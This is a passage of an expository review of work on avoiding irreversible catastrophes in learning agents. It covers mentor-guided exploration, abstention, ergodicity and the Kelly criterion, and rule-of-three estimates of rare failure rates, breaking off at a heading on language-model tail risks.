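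The method needs an estimate of which moves are reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe earlier work in which Grinsztajn and colleagues train a learner to estimate this from recordings. If one state always comes before another, as a whole vase comes before a broken one, the learner infers that it cannot return to the first. This approach has no regret guarantee, and its results depend on what the recordings contain. If every recording of a robot begins at its charger and ends at a warehouse, the learner will infer that the trip is irreversible. It also gets no information about rare accidents that never occur in the recordings.

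### An agent that tries everything

The two-door argument is about a single choice, whereas Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that face danger repeatedly. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. An agent trapped in a pit can meet this standard because no policy does better from there, so the standard is much weaker than vanishing average regret.

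The theorem also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". It says that in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, which would mean nearly maximal rewards for most of the future that the agent cares about. Under this assumption, with probability one, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause it with a probability above some fixed positive level. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, an outcome Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

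The proof first shows that such an agent tries everything. Suppose it keeps meeting a certain situation but stops testing some course of action there after nine attempts. Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the tenth attempt brings maximal rewards for ever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the agent has to approach optimal value there. But it never makes the tenth attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments and misses those rewards in the second. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal.

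The same reasoning applies to any number of attempts, so the agent makes infinitely many. If an action it keeps trying has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying it each time, those chances add up to infinity and the agent is certain to be destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of this result for agents that approach optimal value only on average over time. For these agents, destruction need only become inaccessible in situations that make up a positive share of all time steps.

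"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some outcomes the theorem allows, such as an agent moving to a place with no hazards, where it can no longer reach a destructive state. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word does not suit a chess program, but they argue that an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer reach such a state. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the agent may survive for longer than anyone needs it.

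The theorem does not apply if a designer gives up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example of why stopping can be reasonable. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. After trying the second action without success at step 100, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 that it will never give a reward, and trying again would lose more reward than it could be expected to gain. The agent may miss a large reward by stopping, but it has no safe way to rule out every hidden reward.

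### Advice from someone who avoids traps

Like the listener in the hall, an agent with an advisor has a safe source of information. Kosoy's agent can either act or delegate a step to the advisor, whose action it then observes. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has at least some small chance of taking the best action. If all actions are safe, even an advisor who acts at random meets both assumptions.

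The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the intended action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If not, it delegates to the advisor. In a discussion of the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy explains that the agent need not have seen the advisor take an action in exactly the same state, because it generalises from what it has observed elsewhere.

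If H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can eventually outperform its advisor by a wide margin.

Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, for environments that may have infinitely many states. Mentee hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the cells hid traps that imposed a penalty of 30 units per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned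 more on average than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor's, so it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs are wrong.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this weakness by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. Suppose that L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from its usual behaviour. If it believes a new scheme has a 99% chance of yielding 1 per step and a 1% chance of yielding −100, the scheme's expected value is −0.01 per step, so the agent declines it. If the best value it can foresee falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar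 and Cohen prove that the agent itself never causes certain simple events that no mentor has caused before.

Mentors also take control at random times so that the agent can learn from them. These periods become less likely to start over time, but they get longer. With γ = 0.99, the theorem's formulas imply that mentors are in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion. The guarantee on reward compares the agent with its mentors starting from the agent's current situation, so it does not count reward lost to earlier irreversible mistakes, which only the safety result covers. No computer can run the agent exactly.

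### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's analysis needs a finite number of states and hypotheses, but a robot or a doctor rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Their agent gets no resets, never observes its rewards and can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that enters a trap on the first step therefore loses almost everything if the mentor would have avoided it.

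They prove that regret and the number of queries can both be sublinear in T, which means that each becomes a vanishing fraction of T as the horizon grows. The agent's average reward thus approaches the mentor's, and it needs help less and less often. The word "sublinear" does not indicate how fast this happens. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, regret and queries per step both fall roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

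| Dimensions n | Rate after a million steps | Steps needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent has to apply advice from one state to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent in state s uses the mentor's action for state s′ instead of the one for s, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the states. On an X-ray, for example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually need the same treatment. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, the state description must place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far its current state is from the states where it has already asked the mentor.

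The proof converts an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three steps. Suppose states lie on a line of length 1, L is 1, the horizon is 100 million steps, and the mentor follows one of 1,000 known policies, each choosing between two actions.

- **Fewer corrections.** A learner that hears the right action after every step can follow the majority of the policies still in contention. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. If it asks at random on only one step in 100, about a million times in all, the bound on expected mistakes rises to 900.
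- **Help with unfamiliar states.** The agent follows this learner only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state at most 0.0001 away. Otherwise it asks. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of a catastrophe, so together they add at most 9%. The extra queries number in the tens of thousands.
- **From survival to reward.** The agent's regret has two parts: it may reach worse states than the mentor, and it may act worse in the states it reaches. The small added chance of catastrophe limits both, because in this model a "catastrophe" can stand for any bad transition. Average regret is therefore at most about 9%.

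An agent designed for a longer horizon uses a smaller distance threshold and asks for help more times in total, so the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run tends to zero as the horizon grows. The designer has to choose the threshold to suit the horizon, so this result does not mean that a given agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

The guarantee requires a mentor who is available at every step, answers before the agent acts and follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class must also be simple enough to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that without this limit on the class, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. The mentor need not be optimal or recognise every danger, but the agent only learns to match the mentor. A surgeon who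 makes fatal errors in 1% of operations would train an agent that makes them about as often.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and perfect measurement of the distance between states. Recognising unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem in machine learning.

### Abstaining instead of asking

A mentor may cost too much or answer too slowly. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be negative by any amount. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

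If inputs are usually moderate but occasionally extreme, their average distance from the familiar input can be infinite. When that happens and the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance, an agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once do this.

In the second, every input lies at a distance of T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing might always yield 1 or always lose 999, and the agent cannot tell which from the familiar input. It may lose 999 by committing once or miss out on 1,000 by never committing. As with the two doors, no agent can guarantee vanishing average regret.

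Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore explores only within a distance of ln T, about 14 for a million steps. It divides this region into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. It always abstains outside the region. For any fixed distribution of independent inputs, average regret tends to zero because fewer and fewer inputs fall outside the growing region. The regret bound is loose, however. With one dimension and a million steps, its main term is about 10,000 times a logarithmic factor of 190, or 1.9 million, whereas an agent that always abstained could lose at most a million.

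Their catastrophes are also not quite permanent. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly affects the average over a billion steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying inescapable traps in later work. They also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is plausible for a program that can decline to approve a loan, but not for the driver 30 m from the wall.

### Can a simulator remove the problem?

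An agent in a simulator can open both doors, reset the program and then choose correctly in the real hall. The simulator supplies outside information, so this does not contradict the two-door proof. Simulation is still a strong objection wherever accurate simulators exist. An agent can fall into a million simulated pits without real damage, and if the real pits are in the same places, it never has to fall into a real one.

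However, a simulator contains only the traps that its designers built in or its data included. If there is a 5% chance that it has the two doors the wrong way round, the agent's expected average regret in the real hall is 5%, and more simulated runs do not reduce it, because they would all repeat the same error. Kosoy doubts that a simulation can reflect every relevant detail of surgery or of a spacecraft. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory training did not include.

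A simulator learned from data can fail to reveal a trap even when its average predictions are correct. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for planners that use only the mean of the predicted outcomes. Suppose a run lasts 100 time units, a direct crossing takes 20 and a detour takes 24. In one environment, the crossing is safe. In another, the robot has a 10% chance of getting stuck there until the end of the run, so the expected time is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28. The two environments can have identical mean predictions, and the planner then chooses the same route in both. Its expected loss is four units if it takes the detour when the crossing is safe or crosses when it is not.

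Simulated experience can still greatly reduce how often an agent needs to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set would improve their bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of states with queries. It could act alone where reality resembles its training and ask elsewhere. But it would still have to notice the difference, which is hard when the danger is invisible. A car trained only on dry and wet roads may mistake black ice for wet tarmac and not ask for help.

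## Averages over many copies and the course of a single life

An expected reward and a probability of failure are both averages over many imagined copies of a system. The physicist Ole Peters and others object that a person or a machine lives through only one history and gains nothing from what its copies would have earned. They distinguish the ensemble average, taken across copies, from the time average, taken along one long history. The clearest example of the objection is a game in which nobody ever loses everything, although authors often illustrate it with death or destruction.

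### A favourable game that most players lose

Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, describes a repeated toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's current wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average of the two is a gain of 5%, so mean wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A long series contains about as many heads as tails, so typical wealth shrinks by a factor of √0.9 a round, or about 5%. For players who start with £100, the figures are:

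| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £163 | £59 | 38% |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | £1.5 × 10²³ | £1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.014% |

The mean keeps rising because a shrinking group of players holds an enormous sum. After 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from the about one in 62,000 players who have thrown at least 71 heads.

The result depends on how the game repeats. If a player wins £50 or loses £40 with equal probability each round, whatever their wealth, and can borrow to keep playing after losses, the mean gain is £5 a round. A typical player's average gain per round also approaches £5 over time. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 4,500 has lost money overall.

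Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, explain the difference by identifying the quantity that changes in the same way every round. This is wealth when gains and losses are fixed sums, and the logarithm of wealth when they are percentages. Here the logarithm rises by 0.405 on heads and falls by 0.511 on tails, an expected change of −0.053 a round. By the law of large numbers, the average change over one long history approaches the expected change. They call such a quantity an ergodic observable and propose that people maximise its growth rate.

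### How much to stake

The same criterion appeared in information theory. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who receives sports results over an unreliable wire before the bookmakers do. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time and a winning bet doubles the stake. A gambler who bets everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, the highest possible rate. After ten bets, mean wealth is 6.2 times its starting value, but 99.4% of such gamblers are broke. Typical wealth grows fastest, by about 2% per bet, when the gambler stakes 20% of current wealth each time.

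For Peters's coin toss, let F be the fraction of wealth that the player stakes. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F².

Typical wealth grows fastest at F = 1/4, by 0.62% a round. It stays level at F = 1/2 and shrinks above that. Mean wealth grows by 5F% a round, so a player who wanted the highest mean would stake everything (F = 1).

Kelly's result applies to a game without end, in which a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction and then stay ahead. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, Kelly concedes that the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He adds that if the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and not reinvest the winnings, the right rule would be to maximise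 the expected gain.

The advantage can also take a long time to appear, a point *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes about risky investments. In the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round has only a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. That chance reaches 95% after about 900 rounds.

### What a learning algorithm did with the coin toss

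Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, gave this game to PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the humanoid experiments. The agent chose its stake at each round and trained for 100,000 episodes. The researchers then ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from 100:

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
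|---|---|---|
| change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The ordinary agent learned to bet too much. The two corrected agents did far better but still fell short of the best policy, a constant stake of a quarter, which would have given a median of about 50,000.

The ordinary agent also appears to have the lowest mean, even though it was supposed to maximise the mean, because the sample is too small. When the researchers ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, and even that may be a tiny fraction of the true value. If the agent always bet the same fraction of its wealth, a median of 0.00025 implies a fraction of about 69%, which gives an expected wealth of about 4 × 10¹⁶ after 1,000 rounds. A million runs are too few to include the rare wins that account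 for nearly all of that expected wealth.

The logarithm is the right transformation here because wealth multiplies, but a learner usually has no information about how its rewards grow. The learned transformation uses a recorded run to estimate how the size of the next change depends on the current total. It then rescales the total so that changes have about the same spread at every level. The researchers also tried the exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive learning. With the cautious form of that transformation, the agent learned to stake nothing, which avoids losses but gives up gains.

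They tested the method on two standard control tasks, with five training runs each. In one, a cart had to balance a pole, and the episode ended when the pole fell. In the other, a two-link arm had to reach a target. After training, they lengthened the pole or one of the arm's links. The transformation helped only slightly with the pole, but with the arm it made the difference between success and almost complete failure. The larger improvement came in the task without an absorbing failure.

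In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) add an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual expected reward, instead of learning a transformation. A weight λ sets the balance between growth and expected reward. The estimate is a modified geometric mean that sums the rewards over N steps and takes the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, keeping its sign. With all the weight on growth, their agent also learned to win the coin toss. But their theory assumes an irreducible chain, so it does not cover absorbing failures.

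A third approach, reviewed in the 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues, changes the training instead of the reward. The agent faces the same choice many times within an episode, and its wealth carries over from one choice to the next. Suppose a risky option multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 and a safe one leaves it unchanged. The risky option increases expected wealth as long as the chance of losing is below 56%, but over many rounds wealth typically grows only if that chance is below 44%. Agents trained on single choices switch to the safe option near 56%, while agents trained on long series switch near 44%. According to the tutorial, researchers have tried all three approaches only in fairly simple environments.

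### The delivery robot

The tutorial's delivery robot, which has a 1% chance of destruction on each direct trip, is a different kind of example. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher expected value, about 89 points to 80. This shows that short-term averages can mislead, as the tutorial says, but calculating the ordinary expected value over more than one trip is enough to correct the mistake.

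A robot on the direct route earns 90 points for each successful trip and nothing after its destruction. It completes its kth trip with probability 0.99ᵏ, so its expected total over n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

The safe route yields 80n. The direct route has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route does from 23 trips on. The direct route is also twice as fast, so an owner may prefer to compare equal periods of time. On that basis, the safe route has the higher expected total from 95 safe trips, or 1,900 steps. A learner that discounts later trips also favors the safe route if each trip counts for at least 92% as much as the one before.

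The median behaves differently:

| Trips | Direct route, mean total | Direct route, median total | Safe route, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 852 | 900 | 800 |
| 22 | 1,768 | 1,980 | 1,760 |
| 50 | 3,519 | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 6,120 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 6,120 | 80,000 |

From 23 to 76 trips, the safe route has the better mean but the direct one still has the better median. Choosing by the average over copies is more cautious in this range because that average includes the robots destroyed early, while the median is unaffected by them until they make up half of the fleet. A rarer catastrophe widens the gap. If the risk were one in a million per trip, a typical robot would complete almost 700,000 trips with nothing in its history to show that the risk existed.

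In the coin toss, the mean favours staking everything at every horizon, so looking further ahead does not help. This happens because winnings compound, and permanent ruin alone would not cause it. When Kelly's gambler bets everything, each win doubles what the next one can pay, so the few survivors' fortunes grow faster than their number falls. The robot also risks permanent ruin, but its hundredth delivery is worth no more than its first, so the surviving robots cannot make up for the lost ones in the same way.

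Absorption and multiplicative growth therefore need different remedies. A designer dealing with a permanent failure and ordinary rewards should count the failure and use a long enough horizon. If gains multiply, the designer also has to decide whether to maximise expected wealth.

### The argument against averaging over copies

Peters makes a general argument that an individual should not maximise an ensemble average. It has five steps:

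1. An expected value is an average over many copies of the decision-maker.
2. An individual has one life and cannot use what the copies gain.
3. An expected value should therefore guide an individual only if it equals the individual's average over time, or if many people share their gains and losses.
4. Wealth usually multiplies, so its expected value does not show what happens to an individual over time.
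5. An individual should therefore maximise the growth rate of wealth over time.

The two exceptions in the third step come from an earlier paper by Peters, *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010). The coin toss supports the fourth step. Economists mostly dispute the third and fifth.

Economists' standard theory, expected utility, assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Utility measures how much the person values the outcome, so it need not be proportional to money. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the theory doesn't require anyone to receive this average. A traveller deciding whether to insure a suitcase can consider a loss that may never happen without assuming that there are copies of the traveller who lose theirs. They add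 that the best-known justifications of the theory, by Ramsey, by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage, don't rely on averages over people or over time.

This reply succeeds against the third step. An expected value can be used to weigh possibilities even if it is not a forecast of what anyone will experience. The robot's owner has good reason to avoid a 1% risk on each trip whether there is one robot or a thousand.

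Peters acknowledges that the two theories often lead to the same formula. Maximising the growth rate of wealth that grows multiplicatively is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. The theories differ on why someone should use the logarithm. Peters derives it from the way wealth grows, whereas in expected utility theory it represents one possible attitude to risk.

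An experiment tested these explanations against each other. Participants made 312 choices between gambles that changed their wealth by fixed sums and 312 between gambles that changed it by percentages. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that their choices came close to maximising money in the first setting and its logarithm in the second, as the growth-rate theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the payout depended on only ten randomly chosen rounds in each setting, with limits on the final sum, so participants did not receive the wealth that the analysis assumed. The percentage gambles were also harder to assess. Evidence about how people choose does not settle how they should choose when a loss is permanent.

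### When the growth rate recommends ruin

Doctor and colleagues criticize the fifth step with an extreme example. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. With B, the person has a 99.97% chance of ending up with $10 million and otherwise ends up with essentially nothing.

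Using logarithms to base 10, A's growth rate is −3 per round. B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. The growth-rate criterion therefore selects A, which is certain to ruin the person, over B, which almost certainly makes the person rich.

The choice covers only three rounds, and the first disaster under B becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900. This weakens the possible defence that the growth rate describes an endless process and that B is worse in the long run. Doctor and colleagues add that people also care about what they can spend along the way, which a growth rate does not measure.

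The economist Paul Samuelson had raised related objections to Kelly's rule for decades. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes them as aimed less at Kelly's mathematics than at the claim that every investor should follow his rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, first published in 1979), Samuelson grants that an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will very probably end up richer over many rounds, but argues that this investor may be taking risks that other people do not want.

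In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) accepts Samuelson's theoretical points but defends the practical value of Kelly's rule. The paper reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake, starting with wealth of 1,000. Across 1,000 trials, Kelly's rule gave a median final wealth of 17,269, but one trial ended with 18, a loss of more than 98%. Staking half as much gave a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145, and raised the share of trials that ended ahead from 87% to 95%. Some people would reasonably prefer the smaller stake.

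### Repeating a gamble does not make it safe

Samuelson also examined the idea that an unattractive gamble becomes attractive if we repeat it often enough. He offered colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused a single bet but offered to take 100. Samuelson points out in *Risk and Uncertainty* that a player who takes all 100 is almost certain to end up ahead. The chance of ending up behind is about 0.04%, but the largest possible loss rises to $10,000.

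Samuelson proves that this combination of choices is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the last of the 100 bets, whatever had happened before. That makes the 99th bet effectively the last, so the person would refuse it too, and so on back to the first. The theorem does not apply if winning makes the person willing to take later bets, as it often does in practice.

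The same essay rejects the rule of choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off, which is close to following the typical course of events. This rule would accept a 49% chance of losing a million dollars for a 51% chance of winning a million. It can also rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so it does not always produce a consistent ordering. For a series of 50 trips, it would choose the direct route for the delivery robot because 61% of robots survive them, however much the other 39% lose.

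Expected utility can limit the total risk of ruin if the utilities are suitable. Suppose a person gives ruin a utility of 0, the present a utility of 0.9 and the best imaginable future a utility of 1. No prize can then justify a gamble with more than a 10% chance of ruin. If the person accepts only gambles that do not lower expected utility, their expected utility stays at 0.9 or above. Expected utility cannot exceed the probability of avoiding ruin, because ruin is worth 0 and no other outcome is worth more than 1. The total probability of ruin is therefore at most 10%, however many gambles the person accepts.

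That protection comes from the upper limit on utility, which the general theory does not require. If utility is proportional to wealth, maximizing expected utility means betting everything in Kelly's game. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that people can abuse the free choice of a utility function to justify recklessness. The criticism is fair, since the weight the theory gives to ruin depends on the utilities a person chooses. Peters and Gell-Mann reject an old argument that utilities must have an upper limit, because such a limit would exclude logarithmic utility.

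### If ruin is infinitely bad

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility will refuse any gamble that might leave them with nothing, however small the chance of ruin and however large the prize. This sounds like the right attitude to a catastrophe. It causes no trouble for gamblers who can choose their stake, such as Kelly's gambler with the unreliable wire, because they never have to bet everything.

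Suppose that a drive to the shops carries a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash, and that death counts as zero wealth. The drive then has an expected utility of minus infinity. So do walking and staying at home, where there is some chance of a fatal fall. A person who followed this rule could not rank these options, or prefer a road with one fatal crash a century to a road with one a day. Long-run occupancy of an absorbing state likewise fails to distinguish small risks from large ones.

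One way to restore the ranking is to give ruin a very low but finite value. Suppose a job raises a person's wealth by 10% but carries an added risk of death. If death counts as having a millionth of present wealth, the person should accept an added risk of up to 0.69%. If it counts as having 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of present wealth, the limit is 0.041%. The way wealth grows doesn't determine which value to use, so somebody has to decide how bad death is compared with a gain of 10%, a judgement that expected utility theory already requires.

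Samuelson says that refusing every possible loss might make sense for someone already at the minimum of subsistence. Such a person would also refuse the 100 coin tosses, however unlikely an overall loss became. But refusing every possible loss requires a safe option, and when every option carries some risk, the person has to compare the probabilities.

The growth-rate theory is also limited here because, according to Kelly, it requires that people can reinvest their profits and vary the amount they bet. The delivery robot cannot meet the second requirement, because it cannot send only part of itself through the crowd. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods "are not developed for such a-typical cases" as a coin toss after which the player drops dead. They argue, correctly, that most decisions have a future, but in a one-shot irreversible catastrophe the future may end with the decision.

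### Who can count as an ensemble

Peters accepts an ensemble average as a guide for people who share their gains and losses, and the coin toss shows how much difference sharing can make. Suppose several players each stake all their wealth on a separate coin, and after every round they pool what they have and divide it equally.

| Players in the pool | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
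| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| 100 | +4.9% |

A game that ruins most individuals can make a group of only three players richer if they keep sharing their money throughout the game. If they wait until the end of 100 rounds to share, the group needs tens of thousands of members before it is likely to include the rare winners who produce most of the mean. Each player also needs a separate coin, because a group whose results all depend on one coin does no better than a single player.

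Samuelson makes a similar distinction about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the largest loss it could suffer, whereas dividing the same ships among more people reduces the risk to each owner. If 100 merchants each own one ship, and each ship has a 1% chance of sinking, then on average one merchant loses everything. If each of them instead owns a hundredth of every ship, each loses 1% of their holdings when a ship sinks.

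A fleet owner who replaces destroyed robots is in a similar position. Because the fleet can recover from the permanent loss of one robot, the average over many trips measures what the owner will earn, and the better route depends on the cost of a replacement. In 20 steps, a robot can make two direct trips, worth 178 points before replacement costs, or one safe trip, worth 80. With a 1% risk on each direct trip, the owner should choose the direct route if a new robot costs less than about 4,900 points.

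If the owner does not replace destroyed robots, fleet size does not change which route has the higher expected total. A thousand robots on the direct route earn on average a thousand times what one does, and the safe route still overtakes the direct route after 22 trips. The fleet owner has a more predictable total than the owner of one robot, but each robot is just as likely to be destroyed.

A civilisation can act as an ensemble for harms that strike its parts separately, such as fires, shipwrecks and failed harvests, because those who escape can help those who do not. It can't do so for a disaster that destroys all of it at once, because there are no survivors to share the loss, no replacement, and no later period in which to recover. It can still weigh the probability of such a disaster against what it stands to gain, as expected utility theory recommends, but it can't treat the expected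 loss as one it will bear gradually.

Having many independent risk-takers can make a catastrophe more likely if they all threaten the same thing. Suppose 100 dams each have an independent 0.1% chance of bursting in a year. If they stand above 100 different towns, an insurer can expect about one flood every ten years, and the other towns can pay for the damage. If they all stand above the same town, and any one of them bursting would destroy it, the town has a 9.5% chance of destruction each year, although each dam's owner can correctly report a risk of 0.1%.

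## What operating records can show about a catastrophe that has not happened

The owner of one of those dams could not derive a yearly risk of 0.1% from the dam's own records. If the dam has stood for 50 years, its recorded time in the burst state is zero, and so is its number of bursts per year. A dam with a 2% yearly risk has a 36% chance of producing the same record.

### No failures in n trials

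A clean record does rule out high failure rates. Suppose that n trials are independent and that each fails with probability p. The chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For a dam that has operated for 50 years without failing, the limit is about 6% a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of failure-free records from similar dams, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

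A system that only just meets the target will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

Testing on this scale makes sense only if a failure in a test does less damage than a failure in use. If each trial had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the real catastrophe, the whole test would have a 95% chance of causing it.

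*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. By the rule of three, the project would have needed a million harmless explosions to support that figure. The physicists calculated the risk instead, which they could do because they understood the physical laws involved.

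Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a toxic release requires three valves to fail at once, and each valve passes 300 tests. The rule of three limits each valve's failure rate to about 1%, and multiplying the three limits gives one in a million after only 900 tests. But this is valid only if the valves fail independently. If frost disables all three on one occasion in a thousand, the true rate is about a thousand times higher than the calculated limit, and there is a 74% chance that 300 tests would include no such occasion.

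### From one use to a whole deployment

If each of N uses has the same independent probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

| Number of uses | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

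The expected number of failures, Np, is close to the probability of at least one failure only when Np is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one in a million chance of a harmful output each time. They put the chance of at least one harmful output a day at about 1, but that is the expected number of harmful outputs, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

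A failure-free test as long as the planned deployment is weak evidence that the deployment will be safe. If N trials produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of at least one failure in the next N uses is 95%. To lower that limit to 1%, a developer needs about 300 failure-free trials for every planned use, or 300 billion trials for a billion uses.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

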